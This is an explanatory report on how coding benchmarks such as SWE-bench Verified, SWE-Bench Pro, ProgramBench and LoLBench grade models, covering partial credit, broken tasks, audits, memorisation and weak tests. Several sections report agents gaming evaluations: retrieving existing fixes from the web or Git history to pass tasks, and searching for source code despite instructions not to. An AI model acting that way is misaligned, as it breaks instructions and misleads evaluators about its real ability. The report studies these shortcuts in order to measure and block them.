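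Scoring the parts can also reveal progress that all-or-nothing scoring hides. Suppose a task has ten parts and a model's chance of getting each one right rises from 50% to 80%, then to 95%. If the parts succeed or fail independently, its chance of completing the task rises from 0.1% to 11%, then to 60%. The completion rate rises much more in the second step, although the parts improved more in the first.

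The argument against partial credit is that a nearly working program may be useless. Model B's expense tracker passes 14 of its 16 tests, but it alters users' records, so nobody would want to use it. A typical attempt by the three lowest-ranked models in ExpertCrowd-SWE earns between a fifth and a half of the available credit, but no maintainer could accept half of a change that has to work as a whole. Mandatory conditions help only when the person who wrote the grader has foreseen the fault.

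Unfinished code can still save an engineer time, but partial credit is a poor measure of how much. An attempt that scores 90% might need one corrected line or a complete redesign. The time an engineer would take to finish the work would be a better measure, but recording it would cost far more than running tests.

For hard tasks, partial credit is better for comparing models and tracking their progress, while the share of completed tasks is better for judging whether anyone could use the result. Both numbers come from the same attempts, so there is little reason to publish only one. Artificial Analysis publishes both for GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents. The main score is the share of answers that meet every criterion, and the second is the average share of criteria met. ProgramBench also has two scores.

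Other benchmarks combine the two approaches in a single number. In FrontierCode 2.0, which asks for changes to open-source projects, an attempt scores zero if it fails any "blocking" check and otherwise receives a weighted score. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), agents that write tests for existing code must meet every mandatory criterion, such as covering all the gaps in the current tests. A language model also judges whether the new tests follow the project's conventions, but this doesn't affect the score.

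## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: repository changes graded by developers' tests

SWE-bench gives no partial credit, so its scores depend heavily on the quality of the developers' tests. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of SWE-bench, in 2024. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July.

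### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

On GitHub, an issue is a bug report or a feature request. A developer can resolve one with a pull request, which often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of the pull request, and kept only the pull requests with at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning one that failed without the rest of the change and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks.

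The model receives the issue text and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the new tests. The developers' fix is the reference solution.

Resolving an issue is end-to-end work because the model has to find the files and functions to change, a step called localization, as well as write the change. The average project has about 3,000 files, while the average reference solution changes 33 lines in one or two of them. In 2023, Claude 2 resolved 2.0% of the tasks when a search program chose which files to show it, and 4.8% when it was given the files that the developers had changed.

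The tests can check much less than the task requires. About 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, along with a median of 51 tests that check existing features. Developers wrote the new tests for one particular fix, so the tests can also reject other correct fixes.

### Two ways to reject a correct fix

The pylint task mentioned earlier, pylint-4551, concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that it ignored type hints, which are notes in Python code about the type of value a variable holds. For a class containing `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

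The developers' test file imports `get_annotation`, a function from their fix that the issue doesn't mention, so a patch without that function fails even if it corrects the Pyreverse diagram. A behavioural test could instead run Pyreverse on that class and inspect the diagram.

The task sympy-18199 has a different fault, which is that its tests check for fixes its description doesn't mention. The description covers one bug in `nthroot_mod`, a function in a mathematics library that solves equations about remainders. When asked for numbers whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17, the function left out 0. Zero is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17, so both remainders are zero. The original pull request also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

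The pylint issue leaves out a detail of how the developers wrote their code, the name `get_annotation`, while the sympy issue leaves out some of what the code should do, the extra fixes. A model could solve the pylint issue perfectly without knowing the name, but however skilled it was, it could not know that the other sympy bugs were also meant to be fixed.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. It had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500.

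For the audit that it published in February 2026, OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- 35.5% had tests that demanded particular implementation details, as in the pylint task.
- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description left out, as in the sympy task.
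- 5.1% had other faults.

The audit judged 59.4% of its 138 tasks faulty, which is 82 tasks. If the reviewers judged correctly, at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. The 59.4% rate cannot be applied to the whole benchmark because the sample was not random, and o3 is likely to fail a task that a fault has made almost impossible.

The true share may be higher, because o3's success on the other 362 tasks doesn't show that their tests are sound. Low-coverage tests make a task easier, so selecting tasks that a model fails is a poor way to find such tests.

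### SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* as a harder benchmark whose tasks were less likely to be in models' training data. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of the tasks, 731 are public, 858 are in a private reserve, and 276 come from code that the team bought from startups. The published audits and most published scores cover only the public tasks.

SWE-Bench Pro leaves out the smallest changes. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. The researchers took SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They hoped this would discourage AI developers from training on the code.

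To try to prevent failures like the one in pylint-4551, they also had people rewrite each issue and add a list of requirements based on what the tests check. Where the tests call new functions or classes, the task also gives their names, locations, inputs and outputs. In one task, the model must make Open Library, an online book catalogue, use Google Books when its other sources have no information about a book. The description lists the functions the model must write (`fetch_google_book`, `process_google_book` and `stage_from_google_books`) and the file they belong in.

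### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in July 2026. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed.

In the agent-assisted review, AI agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and studied failed attempts. They had to distinguish real gaps in a task's description from ambiguities that a programmer could resolve by following the project's conventions. A researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the human review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before reading the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

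These percentages are shares of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% in the earlier audit. They could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement.

The reviewers found low-coverage tests and misleading descriptions, as well as overly strict tests and unstated requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

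The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Other researchers therefore can't check the verdicts or recalculate old scores with the broken tasks removed.

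### What a failed task reveals

In 2025, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 read the last 20 steps of each failed attempt at a SWE-Bench Pro task and choose a cause. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had similar scores, resolving 25.9% and 22.7% of the tasks, but they failed in very different ways. GPT-5 submitted no patch in 73% of its failures, mostly because of trouble with its tools, while Opus submitted one in 74%. About half of those patches were "wrong solutions", and only 5% changed the wrong file.

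These runs had a limit of $2 per task. Without it, GPT-5 scored 41.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7%, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Many of the original failures were therefore due to the spending limit rather than the models' ability.

The list of causes also had no entry for a faulty task. If a test rejected a correct patch, GPT-5 had to label the failure as the agent's error, such as "wrong solution", or as "other". OpenAI later judged more than a quarter of the public tasks broken, so some patches labeled "wrong solution" may have been correct.

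The harness also affects the score. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% with a harness that offered only a command line and 50.7% with OpenAI's own Codex.

### How models pass broken tasks

R&D World (2026) lists scores of 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro for Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5. A model that failed every broken task could score at most 83.6% and 72.6%, respectively. The table shows the minimum number of broken tasks Mythos 5 must have passed to reach its scores, assuming it passed all the others.

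| | Verified | Pro, agent-assisted review | Pro, human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Broken tasks | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Score for passing only the others | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5's score | 95.5% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Broken tasks it must have passed | At least 59 | At least 56 | At least 105 |

Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. But this was the main fault in only about 30 of the Pro tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and about 69 according to the engineers. Even if Mythos 5 passed all of those tasks, it must also have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks with other faults, depending on the review.

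A model can sometimes guess an unstated detail. OpenAI accepts, for example, that some models might think to create `get_annotation`. Models may also have become better at inferring what a project's developers would do, which is a useful skill. But a model can also get the detail right because it remembers the original fix or has looked it up.

### Memorised fixes

OpenAI noticed signs of memorisation when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require an option called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this option around version 4.1.

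To look for more evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 could see the answers, so a separate model checked that it had not given too much away. All three models remembered some of the tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task's identifier and part of its description, which mentioned a missing username. It reproduced the fix, including a check for a missing password that was not in the hint.
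- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the developers' code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and gave details of both the issue and the fix, down to the line numbers.

This is strong evidence that these tasks were in the models' training data. It doesn't show how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples rather than a count of the tasks each model had memorized, and a model may have memorized a fix it could have written anyway.

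In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for a similar effect by comparing how models did on older and newer issues. Most models did about equally well on both, but every model scored below 5%, so there were few successes that memorisation could have explained.

When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of memorisation, and no model reproduced an entire fix. The copyleft licences may have helped, but they didn't keep the tasks out of training data altogether. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned about memorisation when reporting their own SWE-Bench Pro results.

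### Fixes looked up during the run

An agent that doesn't remember a fix may still be able to find it. The bugs in these benchmarks come from real projects whose developers have already fixed them, and the corrected code is on the public web. Some benchmark versions also left the corrected code in the project's Git history, the record of changes stored alongside its files.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured how often an agent retrieved an existing fix instead of working it out. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an AI auditor that read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at the public Pro tasks and concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. The agent found the merged pull request or corrected file online in 57% of all attempts and searched the project's history in 9%.

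Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access, except for downloading software packages. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Ordinary run | Past fixes out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, lost less than one point, and GPT models generally lost less than the two models in the table. The restrictions therefore changed the gaps between models as well as their scores.

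The 63% figure makes the problem look larger than the drop in scores does. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in about 400 successful attempts, but it resolved only about 100 fewer tasks without access, so it could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks without looking up the fix. Some of the successes without access may have come from memory, which Cursor's restrictions can't remove. The restrictions also block honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so copied fixes may not account for the whole drop.

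Looking up an existing fix is often sensible in real work but, as Jain argues, it changes what the score means. A company that wants an agent to fix new bugs in its private code can't learn much from the agent's ability to find old fixes on GitHub.

Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% without access to past fixes. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 72.6%, or 65.9% based on the human review. Looking up fixes therefore can't fully explain how models pass broken tasks.

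The Center for AI Safety saw agents use the same shortcuts and also blocked them. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later changes from the repository history that agents can see. Results from before and after such fixes aren't directly comparable. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, 18 points below Cursor's ordinary run of the same model.

### Accepted patches that behave differently

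Both of OpenAI's audits focused mainly on tasks that are too hard to pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked for the opposite error, incorrect patches that pass. They studied 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three coding agents. These agents scored between 53.0% and 62.2% and are now out of date.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran the rest of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. One patch changed how Django encodes session data, apparently in a way that Django's existing decoding function could not read. The test that failed was in a file that the original pull request had not changed.

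The researchers then checked for faults that the developers' tests would miss. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the agent's patch and the reference solution, and prompts it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. It runs each test 20 times on both versions to remove tests with unreliable results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

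Some of the differences were clear mistakes. In one sympy task, the library wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so the library would then accept imaginary coordinates. The patch passed because the benchmark's tests didn't cover that case.

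Other differences were harder to judge. A user of the plotting library matplotlib reported a crash when saving a figure in a format that Python can reload. The agent's patch stopped the crash but left the reloaded figure without its "canvas", the object that displays it. The developers' patch kept the canvas available. The user didn't specify in the issue which behaviour they wanted.

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51, usually because the issue did not specify the relevant detail. For two of the correct patches, the developers had also made a change unrelated to the issue. For the other two, PatchDiff's test used invalid input, for which the program had no defined behaviour.

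From this sample, the researchers estimate that 11% of accepted patches were wrong and that these raised the agents' scores by about 6 points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. The true share could also be higher than 11% because PatchDiff doesn't find every difference.

These results make it risky to fix low-coverage tests by comparing every patch with the reference solution, as EvalPlus did for HumanEval. A HumanEval description usually determines what the function should return, but a GitHub issue often doesn't, and tests can't make up for the missing detail. A test that required the developers' canvas behaviour would reject a patch that might be acceptable, while leaving the test out would mean accepting the patch without knowing whether it is right.

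### How much should a task specify?

SWE-Bench Pro's solution was to write longer descriptions. When Deng and colleagues removed the lists of requirements and function names and gave two models only the rewritten issues, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%.

The researchers attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. That is probably part of the reason, since a model can't reliably guess three function names. But the lists also specify what the software should do. For example, the Open Library requirements state that if Google Books returns several results for one book, the program must log a warning and skip it. Without that instruction, a model might make a worse choice, not just a different one. Running the models with the function names but without the other requirements would help separate the two effects.

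Longer descriptions also change what the benchmark measures. In the Open Library task, the model doesn't have to decide how to divide the work between functions or where to put them, because the prompt includes the developers' choices. Like a ClassEval skeleton, the prompt turns part of a design problem into a series of smaller coding problems. A high score then shows that a model can carry out a detailed plan in a large project, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have made the plan.

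In the earlier expense tracker example, "Add support for yen" leaves the design open, but a test that calls `load_rates("JPY")` would then be unfair. Adding "write a function called `load_rates` that takes a currency code" makes the test fair, but it also tells the model to keep exchange rates separate from the converter. Each added sentence can also contradict the tests, as in the Open Library example, where the two differed over one space or two.

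Behavioural tests, like those in ProgramBench, avoid much of this conflict, but they can't assess every repository change. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks involve refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, so a behavioural test would give the same result before and after.

### What developers report now

Leading developers have largely moved to other coding benchmarks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published for the model's release in November 2026, gives scores for FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 but none for SWE-bench. OpenAI also cited FrontierCode 2.0 when it launched GPT-6.2 that month (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra* featured Terminal-Bench 4.0.

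FrontierCode leaves models more room to improve than SWE-Bench Pro does. Claude Fable 5 scored about 80% on SWE-Bench Pro but 29.3% on the original FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% and Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. A low score doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound, because broken tasks also lower scores.

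Changing the benchmark can also change the ranking. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from projects' histories. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. This fits Cursor's finding that GPT models gained less from looking up fixes, but DeepSWE's tasks also differ from SWE-Bench Pro's in other ways.

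Some developers still use SWE-Bench Pro but take precautions. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes a modified version that keeps agents from finding the answers in the project's history.

Others use private tasks, which models are less likely to have seen and can't look up. Cursor takes the tasks for its CursorBench from real sessions in its editor, and OpenAI has reported results on its internal benchmark, Expert-SWE. Ganhotra objects that nobody outside these companies can check such scores. Wang and colleagues had access to SWE-bench Verified's tasks, tests and patches, so they could show that it had accepted wrong patches.

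## ProgramBench: whole programs judged by their behaviour

SWE-Bench Pro lists function names and requirements because its hidden tests depend on them. ProgramBench doesn't need such a list because the model receives a working copy of the program it has to write.

The copy comes with its user documentation but not its source code. The model can run the program any number of times, with any input, but has no internet access. It must then write source code, in any language, and a script that builds that code into a program with the same behaviour. If the expense tracker were a task, the model might run the original on a yen expense, a misspelt currency and an empty file, note each output, and write a program that produces the same outputs.

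Yang and colleagues took their 200 tasks from open-source command-line programs, mostly written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The smallest, a novelty version of the network tool ping, has 212 lines of code. The median is 8,635 lines, and the largest has 2.7 million. The best-known programs include the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The researchers guess that an average task could take a person or a team days, weeks or months, but they didn't check this by asking people to attempt the tasks.

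The models work through mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness that runs the commands a model gives it. Each run can last up to six hours and 1,000 steps, with no spending limit. Agents ended 98.1% of the original runs themselves, so these limits explain few of the failures.

### Keeping the original code out of reach

The source code for every task is on the public web, so agents could look it up, as they did with past fixes in SWE-Bench Pro. Yang and colleagues tried giving agents internet access but telling them not to search for the code. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, mostly because they had looked up source code.

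The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating. In one run, the agent read the code of outside libraries stored on its machine. Five judges called this a violation and four did not. The researchers blocked internet access entirely. They also let agents run the original program but not read its file, so the agents could not use a decompiler to turn it back into source code.

A model may still remember the code from its training. Yang and colleagues tested for this by making models use a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for the two Claude Opus models, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and barely changed for the rest. The researchers conclude that memorised source code currently has little effect on scores. But the models had already chosen a different language in half of their ordinary runs, so the rule made less difference than it seems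 to. A model might also remember how a program behaves, which would help in any language.

### How an agent writes the tests

Most of the 200 projects have no thorough tests of the finished program, so Yang and colleagues had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 write them. Unlike the models that later attempt the task, this agent can read the source code. It works in a loop:

1. It explores the program, its code, its documentation and any existing tests.
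2. It runs the program on chosen inputs and turns the results into assertions, which are statements that must be true for a test to pass.
3. It measures which lines of the original code the tests have run, and writes more tests to reach the others.
4. An automatic checker flags weak assertions, and the agent revises them.

Finally, the researchers discard any test that the original program doesn't pass every time and any test that a dummy program can pass.

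One test for the database DuckDB creates a small table in which Alice has the value 100 and Bob has 200, then runs the program to load the table and list everyone with a value over 150. The output must include Bob's name but not Alice's. The test calls no function inside DuckDB, so it also works on a copy with completely different code.

The loop produced far more tests than a single request did. When the researchers simply asked an agent for a comprehensive set, it wrote an average of 28 tests per task. The final benchmark has a median of 770 per task and 248,853 in total. About a fifth of those tests come from the projects' own tests.

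The checker looks for tests that almost any program would pass. For example, one weak test requests the help page and checks only that the program exits without an error, so a blank page would pass. The checker cut the average share of a task's tests that the dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%, even before the final clean-up. The stricter tests lowered four frontier models' scores by 20 to 30 points but left their order unchanged.

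A test can still be weak after these checks. Under the published rules, the checker should flag any search for text shorter than 15 characters, yet the DuckDB test searches for "Bob". A program that ignored the query and printed only the last row of the table would pass. Other tests would probably catch such a program, but a dummy program is too simple to reveal this kind of weakness in a test.

### What line coverage can and can't show

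Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during its tests. It is useful because a test can't detect a mistake in code that never runs. Yang and colleagues compared their tests with those of 12 projects whose developers maintain whole-program tests. The table shows eight of these projects.

| Program | Purpose | ProgramBench's tests | Developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
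| Atlas | Manages database structures | 54% | 28% |
| Miller | Processes tables of data | 86% | 72% |
| zstd | Compresses files | 76% | 75% |
| jq | Searches and edits JSON data | 82% | 82% |
| PHP | Runs PHP code | 62% | 65% |
| FFmpeg | Converts audio and video | 47% | 59% |
| Typst | Typesets documents | 66% | 85% |
| Doxygen | Generates documentation | 13% | 25% |

Across all 12 projects, ProgramBench's tests cover an average of 62% of the lines, and the developers' tests cover 66%. The paper's text says ProgramBench trails by more than 10 percentage points on only two projects, but its figures show four. In a broader sample of 100 projects, many of which have mainly unit tests, ProgramBench's tests cover an average of 80% of the lines, compared with 57% for the developers' tests.

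Low coverage is a clear sign that tests are incomplete. About 87% of Doxygen's lines never run during ProgramBench's tests, so a copy could leave out much of what those lines do and still pass. High coverage is less informative, because a test can run a line without checking its result.

One example is cmatrix, a screensaver that fills a terminal with falling text like that in *The Matrix*. According to *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), most of its tests check command-line options, and the few that involve the animation check only that something happened. Such a test could run every line of the drawing code and still pass if the text fell sideways.

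The coverage figures also describe only the original program. A copy may switch to separate code for large files where the original does not, and the test-writing agent had no reason to test file sizes near that switch.

### Exact copies and hidden features

ProgramBench's tests can require very precise output. If the original prints two spaces, the copy may have to print two as well. This requirement is fairer here than in SWE-Bench Pro's Open Library task, because a ProgramBench agent can run the original to check. The agent may also have to reproduce the original's bugs if the tests record them.

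Yang and colleagues argue that every task is solvable because an agent can observe anything the tests check, and they add that all the original programs pass. Those passes are weaker evidence than usual because the researchers discarded every test that the original program failed. The originals would pass even if no agent could realistically discover everything the tests check.

The researchers checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* disputes this, reporting that the tests for seqtk, a toolkit for biological sequences, cover two subcommands that aren't in the documentation given to the model attempting the task. One is `kfreq`, which counts short sequences. The test-writing agent could find it in the source code, but the model would have to guess the name or remember it from training. If the criticism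 is right, the seqtk tests reward memory, as do the SWE-bench tests that require unstated names.

Even documented behaviour can be hard to find, since a program with 20 on-off options has over a million possible combinations. Yang and colleagues consider this difficulty part of the challenge, because developers also have to investigate systems that nobody has fully described. That is reasonable for behaviour a careful user would explore, but success on a very obscure combination may depend more on luck than on skill.

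### From no completed programs to a few

In the original results from May 2026, none of the nine models fully resolved a task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3.0% of the tasks). On average it passed 51.2% of a task's tests, slightly less than Opus 4.6's 52.0%. All nine models did worse on larger and more complex programs. Opus 4.7 averaged 73.8% on the tasks the researchers classed as easy and 25.0% on the hard ones.

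The first success came within a week. The official leaderboard for 11 May shows how much the amount of reasoning mattered:

| Model | Reasoning setting | Fully resolved | At least 95% of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Extra high | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Default | 0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Extra high | 0% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Default | 0% | 3.0% |

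A score of 0.5% means one solved task, which was cmatrix. Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, notes that the two settings used different languages, C and Python, which confirms that the tests don't depend on how a program is written. But the cmatrix tests barely check the animation. GPT-5.5 evidently reproduced the options and messages that the tests cover, but someone would have to watch the screensaver to know whether it looks right.

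Later models have completed more programs. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, appears to show a ProgramBench score of 7.0% (14 tasks) for Fable 5.1, which placed it third of 66 models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the best score may now be higher.

ProgramBench scores reported for the earlier Claude Fable 5 may largely reflect the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's safeguards sent some of Fable 5's requests to Opus 4.8 instead, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened at a rate of 100% on ProgramBench. The benchmark's instructions describe the task as "reverse-engineering" a compiled program, which may have triggered the safeguards against cyberattacks.

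John Yang, the benchmark's lead author, predicted in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) that a model would reach 80% in a year to a year and a half. He expected programs such as FFmpeg to take longer.

### One verdict from 770 tests

ProgramBench counts a task as resolved only if the program passes every test, which is a severe standard when there are hundreds of them. Suppose a program has a 99.9% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent. Its chance of passing all 770 is:

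0.999⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 46%

This is the independence baseline from CodeWalk, applied to tests instead of problems. At 99% per test, the chance of passing every test falls to 0.04%. The chance also depends on the number of tests. At 99.9% per test, a program would pass all 224 tests in the smallest set 80% of the time, and all 14,645 in the largest about once in 2.3 million attempts.

Real test results aren't independent, because many tests rely on the same code. If the copy of DuckDB can't load a table, every test that begins by loading one will fail. Suppose the 770 tests cover 77 features with ten tests each, and each feature's tests always pass or fail together. If each feature independently has a 99.9% chance of working, the program passes everything 93% of the time, although its average test pass rate is 99.9%. If instead no attempt failed more than one test, the same average pass rate would give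 only a 23% chance of passing everything.

Some of ProgramBench's results suggest that failures cluster. A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* noted a case where Opus 4.7 scored 2.9% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.5%, and suspected that the benchmark was broken. A single fault in Opus's program, such as a build error, may instead have made almost every test fail. About 18% of all the original runs passed at most 5% of their tests.

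The test pass rate is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a program works. Yang and colleagues say that using the average as the main score would be "extremely misleading", partly because every task has very simple tests, such as checking whether an option exists or what the help page contains. As in the earlier expense tracker example, a copy could score well while getting every total wrong. The rate can also be too low. A copy that calculated everything correctly but printed an extra blank line might fail hundreds of tests that compare the exact output.

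Setting the pass mark at 95% doesn't solve the problem. A program could fail 38 of 770 tests and still qualify, and those 38 might include every test of an essential feature. At the extra-high setting, GPT-5.5 reached the 95% mark on 27 programs (13.5%) and fully resolved one of them. The other 26 could be excellent copies with a few obscure differences, or they could have serious faults. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* proposes giving important tests more weight, which would help separate these cases, but someone would have to decide what matters in each of the 200 programs.

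### What a failed test reveals

A failed behavioural test shows the command, the expected result and what the program did instead. As with the expense tracker, it doesn't show which part of the code is wrong. The original source code is little help in finding the fault, because the copy may have no matching function.

The test also can't show why the model made the mistake. The model may never have tried that command on the original, or it may have seen the correct output and failed to reproduce it. These are different weaknesses, and a reader can tell them apart only from the run log. Yang told Snorkel AI that if a model doesn't explore the original enough, its skill as a programmer doesn't matter. He recommends reading at least one or two logs by hand before using a language model to analyse the rest.

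Yang and colleagues sorted the commands in the logs into types, such as running the original program, reading files and writing code. The models worked in very different ways:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Median commands per task | 17 | 868 |
| Typical share of the final code from one edit | Nearly all | 44% |
| Average changes to existing files | 1.2 | 18.3 |
| Average cost per task | $0.33 | $27.09 |
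| Average test pass rate | 38.3% | 48.5% |

GPT-5.4 explored briefly, wrote almost the whole program at once and rarely revised it. Sonnet alternated between exploring and writing, and passed more tests at about 80 times the cost. Across all the models, runs with more steps scored only slightly better. The correlation was 0.27, and much of it came from differences between models. The logs therefore don't show that GPT-5.4 would have matched Sonnet by working for longer. An experiment that made the same model explore more could test this.

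Yang and colleagues have published logs and test results for each task, so other researchers can look for causes that the main score does not show.

The researchers also had to read the code to learn how the models designed their programs. They compared the originals with 207 solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests. The median solution had 1,173 lines in three files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Most solutions had nearly all their code in one or a few files, with fewer but longer functions than the originals. Opus 4.7's solutions had a median of 39 functions, compared with 133 in the originals.

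Some of these solutions were probably shorter because they were incomplete, since they could still fail up to a quarter of the tests. Many were also in Python, which often needs fewer lines than C. Neither explains why the models put so much of the code in so few files, but the instructions required only identical behaviour, not code that someone else could easily maintain.

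## LoLBench and Terminal-Bench: finding the cause of an end-to-end failure

A failed ProgramBench test shows what a program got wrong, but a researcher has to read the run log to find out why. To find the causes of failures on *LoLBench*, a benchmark from September 2026, Peng, Wu and colleagues labelled the mistakes in the logs of failed runs and gave some agents extra information to see how many of the failures would disappear.

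### From a proposal to a task

Large open-source projects often discuss a major change in an "enhancement proposal" before anyone writes the code. The proposal explains what the change should do and outlines a design. One proposal for CPython, the standard version of Python, was to replace the parser, which works out the structure of a program from its text. The developers still had to decide how the new parser would fit with the rest of the code.

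Peng and colleagues turned 100 proposals from 29 projects into tasks. The agent receives the proposal and the project as it stood before the change, and must write the change without internet access. Proposals average about 5,000 words, and projects average 2.4 million lines of code. The developers' own changes added or removed an average of about 5,500 lines across 65 files. The same average for SWE-bench Verified is 38 lines.

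The proposals leave most of the detailed design to the agent. They name only 7.3% of the classes that the developers changed. SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, lists the names of new functions and classes that its tests call.

Each task has pass-to-pass tests for existing features and fail-to-pass tests for the new behaviour. The fail-to-pass tests use the software's public interface, so an agent can organise its code differently from the developers. Peng and colleagues linked each of these tests to the section of the proposal it checks, so they can report how many sections an agent completed.

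### Wrong solutions that check the tests

To find out whether wrong code could pass the tests, the researchers changed one requirement in a proposal and had language models alter the reference solution to match, which made it wrong under the original proposal. Suppose a proposal for the expense tracker said that amounts without a currency are in dollars. The altered program might treat them as euros, and it would still pass if every line in the tests named a currency.

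The researchers kept 1,688 of these wrong solutions, called mutants, all of which still passed the pass-to-pass tests. About 71% broke a specific requirement, as in the dollar example. Another 9% left out or reversed a whole section of the proposal, and 19% changed how the program worked, for instance by continuing to call the old code.

The projects' original fail-to-pass tests caught only 61% of the mutants. AI agents then wrote more tests for the surviving mutants and for code that the existing tests had not run. The number of fail-to-pass tests rose from 1,480 to 2,234, and together they caught 96% of the mutants.

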